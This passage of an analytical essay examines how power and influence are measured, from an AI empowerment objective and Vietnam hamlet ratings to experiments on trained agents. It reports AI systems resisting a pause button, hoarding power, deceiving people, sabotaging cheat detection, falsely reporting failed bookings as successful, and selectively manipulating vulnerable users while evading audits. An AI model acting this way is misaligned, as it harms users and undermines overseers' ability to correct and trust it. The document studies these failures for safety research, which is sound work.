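In the coin-toss case, the person can reach each of the four outcomes with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 2, and the coin tosses would score the same as two certain outcomes. A higher ζ therefore gives the AI a reason to make people's options more reliable, not just more numerous.

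The last two rows come from a simple model of human error, in which a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular other one. Empowerment does not account for such errors, so an AI that maximised it would offer as many options as possible. For this person, W is highest with 19 options, and with 1,000 it is lower than if she had no choice.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the same form of sum from a list of conditions, but with a lower score for goals that take longer to reach. One condition is that adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and another is that power should add up across independent parts of life. The conditions require ζ to be above 1 but do not set its exact value. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, partly for its symmetry. With that value, a person who can bring about any of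 eight outcomes at will has 3 bits of power, and a person who gets one of the eight at random has −3.

Because of that symmetry, W can rise when an AI replaces chance with its own choice, even if the person has no more say than before. If chance would send someone to one of eight states and an AI picks the state instead, W rises from −3 to 0. The 2025 paper contains a small case of this. A person wants either task A or task B and has two buttons, but does not know which button does which. She has to guess, so W is log₂(2 × (1/2)²) = −1 bit. If the AI performs task A without asking her, W is 0.

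The AI does better still by labelling the buttons and committing to obey them, which brings W close to 1 bit if she rarely makes mistakes. The 2025 version encourages such commitments by assuming that people expect the worst from the AI unless it has ruled that out. This addresses a failure that measuring empowerment cannot reveal, in which an assistant plans to do what someone wants but she cannot know how to ask for it.

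By a similar argument, the AI asks for confirmation before it carries out an order, since the order may be a mistake. How many times it asks depends on fine details of the calculation. For a patient person who errs 10% of the time, it asks twice under the 2025 calculation but only once under the 2026 one, because the newer formula also counts the delay in the round that succeeds.

### Several people and soft maximisation

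To combine people's power, the AI gives each person a score of −2^(−ξW) and adds up the scores. W is the person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, a person with no bits scores −1, a person with one bit scores −1/2, and a person with two bits scores −1/4. Nobody can score above 0, so making a powerful person more powerful adds very little to the total.

Suppose a user and a bystander have one bit each, for a total of −1. If the assistant takes the bystander's only bit and gives the user ten more, the total falls to about −1.0005. A plain sum of bits, like the joint objective of Yang and colleagues, would rise from 2 to 11. The first way of totalling power therefore addresses the bystander problem directly. A further exponent gives the AI a similar reason not to take power from people today to give them more later.

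With ξ = 1, however, a person's last choice is protected only against being taken to benefit one other person. If three people have one bit each, the total is −1.5. Taking the only bit from one of them and raising the other two to three bits each gives a higher total, −1.25. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against *k* others with one bit each if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others would take a ξ of about 20, and the AI would then attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

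Inequality aversion also doesn't always lead to equal shares. If the number of bits people get from money is proportional to the amount, the AI splits the money equally. But in one of the 2025 examples, bits grow with the square of a person's share, and the AI gives everything to one person. Influence may well work like that in some settings, for instance where a majority shareholder controls a company.

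The remaining choice is *soft maximisation*, in which the AI usually picks the action with the best long-term score but sometimes picks a worse one. Each action has a long-term score Q, which is always negative, and the AI picks it with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β). With β = 5, an action that scores −1 is 32 times as likely as one that scores −2. Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation might drive those aspects to very bad levels, as in Neth's example of the omitted feature.

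Soft maximisation is weak protection against large errors in the metric. If a flaw gives some harmful action a score of −0.1 while the best honest action scores −1, the AI is 100,000 times as likely to pick the harmful one. Soft maximisation also means the AI sometimes picks worse actions. In another 2025 example, some switches would destroy the world, and such an AI will sometimes press one. A lower β makes this more likely.

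The 2025 paper tests the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a simulated person from the rest of the grid. A robot that did not know where the person wanted to go learned, in all five training runs, to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The last step is encouraging because one of the failures in the experiment on bystanders was an assistant blocking a path. But with only one person in the grid, the test could not show whether inequality aversion works. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and its authors plan a companion paper on estimating the metric at larger scale and testing it.

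### What an AI could still exploit

The most serious loophole is in the list of possible goals, because an AI can take away an important choice and make up for it with a trivial one. Suppose Ann can choose between two flats and among 1,000 shades for her lamp, and never makes mistakes. If each combination of flat and shade is a goal, she has log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, of power. An AI that chooses her flat takes away one bit, but it can restore that bit by giving her a second lamp that she can turn on or off. If the list treats flats and shades as separate goals, the loss is even easier to offset. The sum is then 1,002, choosing her flat lowers it to 1,001, and one extra shade brings it back to 1,002.

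Both results follow from Heitzig and Potham's deliberate requirement that every goal count equally. They acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the metric or invite manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest, as one alternative, replacing the list with every possible state of the world. But then the score depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world. If the model distinguishes a thousand shades of lamplight, Ann scores as having a great deal of power over her lamp. Thorstad's Dreamland exposed the same weakness in the power-seeking theorems.

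The AI's estimate of human power can also rise because its model of people has changed. If it comes to believe that the person with 19 options is about 150 times as likely to pick the option she intends as any other, instead of 20 times, its estimate of her power rises from 2.4 bits to 3.9, even though nothing has changed for her. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking", and ask for independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

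An AI with an accurate model might instead deceive people. The 2025 paper describes two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Someone who expects the other to defect does best to cooperate, so the AI can get both to cooperate by making each falsely believe that the other will defect. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total score is about −3.6, against −10 when one person defects and both know what to expect. To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI expects them to do.

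The objective also does not limit the AI's own power. In one example, an AI opens boxes full of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands over the switches that people can use and keeps the rest, because handing over useless ones would delay the next box. It ends up with more power than the person it is helping. That may be harmless while the AI has no use for the leftover switches, but it will operate them if opening the next box requires it.

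An AI that maximises human power may even resist being turned off. People can do less without a useful assistant, so the AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it. It will usually leave a pause button working, but Heitzig and Potham simulated a case in which a person has 100 units of power while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused. If the AI estimated that someone had more than roughly a one in eleven chance of pressing the pause button at each step, it disabled that button as well. It would do this to preserve human power, but if it overestimates how much it helps, people lose the means of correcting it.

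Heitzig and Potham propose changes that would reduce some of these problems. The AI could assume that it has a small chance of breaking down at any time, which would discourage it from making people depend on it. It could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, so that Ann's flat would count for more than her lamp, but it would then have to learn about people's goals after all. Or designers could use the metric as a limit rather than a target. An assistant would pursue its user's goal but could take only actions that it did not expect to lower the total power of everyone affected. It could not freeze a bystander to clear the user's path unless it found something like a second lamp to make up the loss.

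## Does a rising count mean rising control?

Giving Ann a second lamp raises her score without giving her any say over where she lives. Real counts of influence may fail in the same way. Governments and companies have tracked their influence by counting for much longer than AI researchers have, and a few of their counts can be compared with what happened. The fullest record comes from the Vietnam War, when the United States tried to measure every month how much of South Vietnam's population its ally controlled.

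### The hamlet ratings

In the Second World War, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. Vietnam had no front line, and *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) explains that occupying ground no longer showed that an army was winning. In February 1966, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the American commander, General William Westmoreland, a list of goals for the year. One was to raise the percentage of the population living in secure areas, which made that percentage a target before anyone had a good way to measure it.

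The figures depended heavily on what officials counted. According to Pentagon tables from November 1966, in a file released by the CIA (1966), the government had secured areas containing about half of the population but only about a third of the hamlets. The population figure included the cities, while the hamlet figure covered only hamlets that the government planned to pacify. Officials calculated how many hamlets the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, controlled by subtracting the hamlets in other categories from the total on that list. According to a note to the table, the result probably understates Viet Cong control because it leaves out hamlets that were not on any list.

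The Hamlet Evaluation System replaced these figures in January 1967. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet on 35 topics, from Viet Cong attacks to schools and drinking water. Grades ran from A, worth 5 points, to E, worth 1, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Officials reported the total population of hamlets graded A, B or C as "relatively secure".

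The overall grade averaged three security factors with three development factors. A hamlet that got a D for every security factor and a B for every development factor averaged 3 points, which is a C, so its people counted as relatively secure. A new clinic could therefore offset the presence of a Viet Cong squad in the overall grade, much as the second lamp made up for the flat.

### The advisers and their incentives

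The army commissioned a test of the ratings within months. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) sent teams to 40 districts from August 1967 to find out how advisers decided on their grades and whether others would have given the same ones.

Many advisers graded hamlets they seldom saw. Of the 39 for whom there were figures, 13 had visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets. The share was higher among advisers who thought security in their district was poor, at 7 of 11. Advisers therefore had the least first-hand knowledge of the districts where government control was most in doubt. Three quarters of advisers named the South Vietnamese district chief as a source, and nearly half named village or hamlet chiefs. These chiefs presumably wanted their own areas to look well run.

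An adviser also had a reason to show progress, because the provincial officer who reviewed his hamlet report evaluated his performance. Pool and colleagues found little sign that this affected the grades. Provincial staff denied using the grades to judge advisers, and only one adviser in forty said he considered how his superior would react to them. Two said a district chief had pressed them to change a grade, and neither had given in.

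These are people's accounts of their own honesty, and although they were given anonymously, the grades are better evidence. Advisers who inflated their grades to earn promotion would probably have raised them steadily over a tour. Instead, advisers made the most changes in their fifth month, and only slightly more of those were upward than downward. Pool and colleagues acknowledged that some deterioration may have gone unreported. They also warned that advisers might feel pressed to show progress if headquarters put more emphasis on the ratings, and recommended keeping the ratings out of performance reviews.

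### A comparison with other judges

In 28 of the districts, Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials from 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the answers into grades and compared these with the advisers' grades. They measured reliability, meaning agreement between judges, because nobody had a true measure of control to compare the grades with.

| Compared with the advisers' grades | Overall | Security | Development |
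|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | Not calculated | Not calculated |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" and a reasonably reliable guide to trends in security, but they were less sure about development.

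The security correlation of 0.53 is respectable, since the analysts' grades also contained errors, which lower any correlation. It gives a rough measure of the regressional mechanism's strength. A hamlet one standard deviation above average on the adviser's security grades would, on average, be only about half a standard deviation above average on the analysts' grades. Many of the hamlets with the highest ratings would therefore have been less safe than those ratings suggested.

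But the judges were less independent than they appear in the table. Advisers got much of their information from chiefs, so when the two agreed, the adviser might have been repeating what the chief had told him. The analysts worked from the same interviews and always chose a grade within the range set by residents and chiefs. The residents were the most independent group, and advisers' grades were within one letter of theirs in 68.9% of hamlets, barely more than the 66.8% expected by chance. Where they differed by more than one letter, the adviser was more optimistic in 31 hamlets and the residents in two.

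Residents had too little information for a separate comparison on security, so their disagreement may have been mostly about schools and clinics. On security, advisers were no more optimistic than the other judges, and perhaps slightly less so. Pool and colleagues argue that a steady bias towards optimism would leave the trend intact, which is right if the bias is in fact steady.

The interviewers also never entered hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong, because they were too dangerous. Of the 106 hamlets in the study, one was graded A and the rest B, C or D. Including the extremes might well have raised the correlations, since it is easier to tell a safe hamlet from an enemy one than a B from a C. Still, the study did not check the ratings in the places where the government had the least control.

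### Before and after Tet

The interviews took place before the Tet offensive, which began at the end of January 1968 with attacks on cities and towns throughout South Vietnam. Just before the offensive, the system classed about two thirds of the population as relatively secure. The figure fell to about 60% the following month, then passed three quarters by the end of the year and 90% in the early 1970s.

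The hamlet count at least partly reflected real control, because it fell when advisers reported that hamlets had become less safe. The idle test accounts in the earlier example would have stayed on the register even after a complete loss of control over the network. But the hamlet ratings gave no warning. They described how hamlets were doing against the pressure that the Viet Cong were applying at the time. A hamlet can be quiet because the government is strong there or because its enemies are preparing something elsewhere, and the two cases may look the same until somebody challenges the government.

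The same problem appeared on a larger scale at the end of the war. The US National Archives' user note to the surviving files (NARA, 2023) lists monthly records up to January 1974. About fifteen months later, South Vietnam fell to an invasion by the regular North Vietnamese army. The ratings were designed to detect guerrillas and political organisers in villages, and may have correctly shown that their numbers had fallen. This is close to the extremal mechanism, because years of rising scores in a guerrilla war were weak evidence that the government could survive an attack with tanks once American troops had left.

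The percentage could also rise without the government gaining any territory. Suppose a district has 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 live in secure hamlets. If fighting drives 2,000 of the others into a camp beside the district headquarters, the secure share rises from 60% to 80%, although the government holds the same hamlets as before. In one sense it does control more people, but moving people to where the score is high raises the measure directly, which is the causal mechanism.

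### The redesign of 1969 and 1970

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016) reports that two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match actual conditions. The United States hired a consulting firm to produce a more objective grading system. In the new version, piloted in 1969, advisory staff answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions and a computer calculated the grade.

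The computer began by treating the five grades as equally likely for every hamlet. It had a table for each question, giving the probability of each answer in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on, and used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the grades after each answer. For example, suppose the answer to a question is that there was no attack this month, and the table gives that answer a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in the others. These add up to 3, so dividing each by 3 gives the new probabilities of the grades. The average score is then

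(5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.53,

which the computer would round to 4, a B. If the table had instead said 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average would have been 3.33 and the same answer would have produced a C.

So the grades depended on the tables, which were based on officers' estimates rather than data. The designers sent questionnaires to officers in the field asking them to estimate the probabilities. The replies varied widely and often did not add up to one. John Penquite, who led the design, said of expertise on Vietnam, "There are no experts." His team dropped the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. The computer calculated 19 scores of this kind for different subjects, rounded each one, and combined them two or three at a time into a single grade. The firm ran out of time and wrote the rules for combining the scores in a hurry, without properly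 considering them.

The redesign stopped advisers from awarding grades directly, but an adviser could still guess that reporting an attack would lower a hamlet's grade. Keeping the weights secret would have made it harder to push a hamlet over a threshold, though it would not have made the weights correct. The evidence on whether they were secret is indirect. The system's user guide contained tables for combining the scores, according to NARA's list of documents, whereas Dell and Querubin had to get the probabilities from uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington. Advisers may therefore have been able to learn the general structure but not the weights.

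### What the ratings could predict

Later studies of the war that used the ratings provide another test of them, since meaningless ratings should not predict anything. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) found that killings of civilians varied with the level of control. The Viet Cong mostly killed selected individuals where they were dominant but not in full control, while indiscriminate violence by the government and American forces was concentrated where the Viet Cong were strongest.

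Some of this relation could be built in, because advisers reported Viet Cong attacks, among other things, when rating a hamlet. But if that were the whole explanation, we would expect selective killings to be most common in the hamlets with the worst ratings. They were most common in hamlets with somewhat better ratings, where theories of civil war predict that insurgents have enough informers to find their opponents but still have opponents to find. This is good evidence that the ratings contained real information about control, at least when averaged over many hamlets. It doesn't show that a given hamlet's grade or the national percentage was right.

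Dell and Querubin's own test uses the rounding. Planners saw only the final grade, and the air force used it as one factor in choosing where to bomb. When two nearly identical hamlets fell on either side of a threshold, the one just below it was significantly more likely to be bombed. Comparing such hamlets shows that an increase from no strikes to the average number made a hamlet 27 percentage points more likely to have a local guerrilla squad (38% of hamlets had one overall) and the village government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. During the pilot, when the computer produced grades but nobody distributed them, being just below a threshold made no difference. An earlier study by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) also found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

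In this case the count tracked security correctly, but people used it badly. Security got worse after the bombing, which lowered the next quarter's score and made further bombing more likely. The score and security fell together, so Goodhart's law doesn't describe this case. Hamlets just above and just below the thresholds had been alike until one of them was bombed, which shows how little a single grade could mean.

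The ratings were of some use for comparing districts and following trends in village security, but much less for judging how close the government was to managing without outside support. Errors in individual grades and the change from guerrilla war to invasion limited their usefulness more than dishonest advisers did, at least on the evidence from 1967.

### Districts in Afghanistan

The US-led NATO mission in Afghanistan made a similar count. It sorted the country's roughly 400 districts into five classes, from government control through contested to insurgent control. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) published the results in its quarterly reports. The government controlled or influenced about 72% of districts in November 2015 and about 54% in October 2018. SIGAR reported in April 2019 that the mission had stopped making the assessments because it considered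 them of limited value to its commander's decisions.

This count was falling, so it is hard to accuse its producers of inflating it to show success. The decline reflected real Taliban gains, but the level was less reliable. In many districts, government control meant a garrison in the district centre that relied on American air support, and when that support ended in 2021 the remaining districts fell within months. As in Vietnam, the failure was mainly extremal, because the classes described who held a district with foreign help, not who would hold it alone. Ending the count did not correct this and left the public with one fewer sign of which way the war was going.

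### Bought stars on GitHub

Advisers and military staff had to judge each hamlet or district before they could count it. Counting relationships usually requires no judgement, and the count can be much easier to falsify. On GitHub, a website where programmers share software, users can give a project a star because they like it or want to find it again. Other programmers and some investors treat the number of stars as a sign of popularity, and sellers offer stars in bulk.

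Hao He, Haoqin Yang, Philipp Burckhardt and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records for stars of this kind. Their study first appeared in 2024 as *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, and a later version raised the number to six million. Their program looks for accounts that star a project and do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within a short time of one another, as accounts run by one seller would. Because such accounts may also star ordinary projects to look genuine, the researchers kept only projects with an abnormal burst of suspicious stars, which left more than 18,000. The stars are only suspected fakes, since no one has a confirmed list to check them against, but GitHub had since deleted about nine in ten of the flagged projects, far more than usual.

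The bought stars were adversarial for a programmer who relied on the count, because other people were manipulating it for their own ends. For the buyer, purchasing them was a causal intervention, like rewriting a pupil's marks. An account that exists to sell stars will never use the software, report a fault or recommend it to a colleague.

Yet the fake stars had some effect, because real people believed them. Projects with more fake stars attracted more real ones for up to two months, although the effect was three to four times smaller than that of real stars. After that, the effect became negative. The study tracked projects over time and was not an experiment, so the projects that bought stars may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an inflated count can produce a little real influence for as long as people believe it.

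That could be long enough to do harm. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software, for example disguised as pirated programs or game cheats. The people behind these projects didn't need a lasting reputation, only a few victims before GitHub removed the project. This weakens the argument that cheating on a measure is self-limiting, because these buyers wanted the false count for what it would get them from other people, and having it did not satisfy them.

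### Checking an AI agent's count

Managers could settle the question more cleanly for an AI agent than it was settled for hamlets, because they can experiment on a network in ways that nobody could on a province. Suppose the maintenance agent's register grows from ten systems to 1,000. The managers could draw 100 entries at random and have the agent try a harmless, reversible change through each one, such as rerouting a small amount of marked traffic. If only three of the changes worked, probably between 1% and 9% of the register gave the agent any control over traffic. If nearly all of them worked, and the total traffic the agent could move had grown in step with the register, the count would be a sound measure of the agent's control.

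A random sample can miss an entry that matters more than all the others combined. If one of the 1,000 systems is the login server, a random sample of 100 will leave it out nine times in ten. The managers should therefore also test the systems that could give the agent access to the most other systems, including any that are not on the register.

The wars suggest three further conditions for the check. The checkers should rely on the network's own traffic logs rather than the agent's reports, since Pool's judges agreed best with advisers when both had been listening to the same chiefs. They should include the systems that are hardest to inspect. They should also test the agent's control against opposition, for instance by having engineers try without warning to take back some of the systems. An agent may appear to control a server only because nobody else has wanted it, or may appear to have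 lost one that it can recover in minutes.

An agent that gathers followers or contacts needs a different test. It could ask a randomly chosen half of them to do something small, such as try a piece of software, while an observer records how many in each half do it. The difference between the halves is the agent's influence over them on that request. If the difference per follower stayed the same as the following grew, the count would be tracking influence. If the newest thousand followers did nothing they wouldn't have done anyway, they would add nothing to the agent's direct influence. The total might still impress outsiders, as bought stars impressed programmers. The observer would therefore also have to compare how strangers respond when they can and can't see the follower count, and repeat the comparison after a few months.

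## Do trained agents pursue influence beyond its purpose?

An agent could pass all of those tests of its control and still not use that control for anything its managers wanted. Researchers have looked for this failure in two ways. Some rewarded an agent only for achieving its purpose, then checked whether it had come to pursue the means to that purpose. Others rewarded influence, or a score that depends on it such as votes or approval, and checked what the agent gave up to get more. The first approach has given clearer results, but mostly in small games. Experiments using the second were mostly on language models, and their results make it harder to tell which goal a model was pursuing.

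### Surplus keys and shields

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the clearest case, an agent trained in a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent was rewarded for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key, and picking up a key earned nothing. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and the agent did best by collecting them all. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

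A key gives the agent a small amount of influence because it lets the agent do something later. With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open another chest. With 10 keys and 5 chests, a sixth key increases the count but not what the agent can do, and fetching it delays opening the chests. The agent behaved as though its reward conflated a means with an end, in Marklund and colleagues' sense, although its actual reward was correct throughout.

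Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because it came across keys more often than it opened chests, which is Carlsmith's point about faster feedback. Training also gave the agent little reason to avoid detours, because at their discount rate of 0.999, a 100-step detour lowers the value of later rewards by only about 10%.

The researchers present the key-collecting goal as a hypothesis, and another of their experiments suggests caution in attributing any such goal to an agent. In a game called CoinRun, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. One part of the agent chose its actions and another estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent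 ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The two parts had learned different mistaken goals, so an agent like this may not have a single goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure with shields. Their agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid that began with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost one for running into a monster, unless it held a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Training games lasted 25 steps, and some monsters nearly always survived that long. In test games of 200 steps, the trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples.

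These agents still collected apples, but they collected fewer apples and more shields than agents trained on 200-step games. Shah and colleagues place them between agents that always want shields and agents that want them only when there are monsters. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced play after the last monster was gone, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. A similar change to training also helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

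Both experiments are old, and each network learned only one game. They still show that an agent can come to overvalue a means even when its reward is correct. They also suggest an easy fix, which is to include situations in training where the means is useless. Designers can do this only if they know which means the agent might overvalue. For example, a company that suspected its maintenance agent of hoarding systems could give it training jobs in which extra systems only slow it down.

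Researchers still use Keys and Chests to test remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classes most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as "approximately non-distinguishing", because an agent that also valued keys for themselves would do nearly the same as one that cared only about chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish the two agents, because the one that valued keys would spend a long time fetching the seven keys it could not use.

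### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues also gave an early example with a language model. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten short dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. Gopher did well on sums with one or three unknowns. When a sum had none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions told it to give the answer once it had all the values. Gopher had asked for information it did not need. But it had received no training on this task and was continuing a pattern from ten examples that all contained questions, so copying that pattern explains its behaviour at least as well as a goal does.

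In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat during training and then also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. They had given it documents describing ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on programming tasks where it could use them. So a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to settings where nobody rewarded it. This case involved cheating and sabotage, though, and it isn't obvious that an agent trained to gather access would also keep gathering it without reward.

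The SysAdmin experiment is closer to the question, but the extra access in its tasks looked useful, as a key does when there are chests left to open. A language-model version of the surplus-keys test would have to include extra access that the model knows is useless.

### Power in text adventures

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues took the opposite approach and studied agents that had a reason to be ambitious. Their benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventure games written by humans, with more than half a million scenes in total. The player chooses among a few actions in each scene and earns points for reaching achievements that the game sets.

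To measure power and harm, Pan and colleagues had language models label the scenes in advance, recording whether an action brought the player things like money or influence over other people, and whether it deceived or injured anyone. They added up the labels along an agent's path to get a score for power and a score for harm, then compared these with the scores of a player who chose at random. This method doesn't require asking an agent why it did something.

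An agent trained only to earn achievements gained somewhat more power and did somewhat more harm than the random player. Pan and colleagues then tried to make agents behave better by telling language models to act morally and by making the trained agent less likely to choose actions that a separate model judged harmful. Both methods reduced harm, but the agents usually earned somewhat fewer points. The researchers concluded that reward and ethical behaviour were in some tension but that agents could improve on both.

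MACHIAVELLI is better evidence about harm than about whether agents seek power for its own sake. In many of its games, becoming rich or winning an office is an achievement or the only way to reach one, so an agent that becomes mayor may be doing what the game rewards. We would need to see what the agent does once no achievement is left to know whether it seeks power beyond that, and the benchmark doesn't isolate this. The language models that Pan and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4, are also several generations old.

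### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) rewarded influence more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. An audience of twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, wrote down what they thought of both messages and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. *Text feedback* did the same and also trained the model to predict what each of the twenty people had thought. Afterwards,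 each trained model competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

The abstract reports three pairs of results, all of which are easy to misread. Sales rose by 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, vote share by 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement by 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation.

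The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 7.5% gain in engagement means the audience preferred the trained model's post in 57.5% of comparisons. The increases in harm are relative increases over small starting rates. The pairs for sales and elections each combine results from two different training runs. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The table below pairs each gain with the change in harm from the same run, using text feedback throughout.

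| Task and type of harm | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
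| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Even this small increase is doubtful, because the whole difference comes from one run. GPT-4o ran each check three times, and in the other two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training.

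The number of Qwen's news posts containing disinformation, however, rose from about 17 to about 49, and all three checks agreed closely. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78. Similarly, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but an audience that cannot check a claim may well prefer a more specific one. This is an example of Neth's problem of the omitted feature, because the measure being optimised did not include truth.

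But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so a model does not have to invent things to gain an audience. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not.

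The influence was at least partly real. When people compared pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. They only said which pitch made them more likely to buy and didn't spend any money, but the two rates are closer than one might expect.

Rewarding a model for influence over an audience can make it less honest, though in this experiment the drop was usually a point or two, and in one case honesty increased. The experiment could not show a model accumulating influence, because winning one comparison gave the model no advantage in the next.

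### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a chatbot on its own users' approval. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and another model judged whether each user would have given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely.

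In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or sometimes to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved when they got it. The chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to play down the risks when people asked whether to try something dangerous. These changes took only a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

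Perhaps unsurprisingly, a model learns to please people who reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues found a more important result when they made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit and the rest sensible. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from how they described themselves, encouraged their harmful plans, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everybody would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, so training favoured treating the two groups differently.

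This makes the failure hard to find. If an auditor read 100 conversations at random, about two on average would involve vulnerable users, and roughly one audit in eight would include none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language gave this chatbot about the same scores as before training, so they didn't reveal the failure either.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did not greatly reduce the harmful advice in therapy conversations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded in the booking task, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

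All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their feedback was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, because that result requires only a few real people to reward bad advice. The chatbot also had little chance to build up influence over anyone, because its conversations were one or two turns long. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show whether the problem would get worse. The chatbot learned to influence whoever was about to rate it, which is different from learning to keep people dependent on it.

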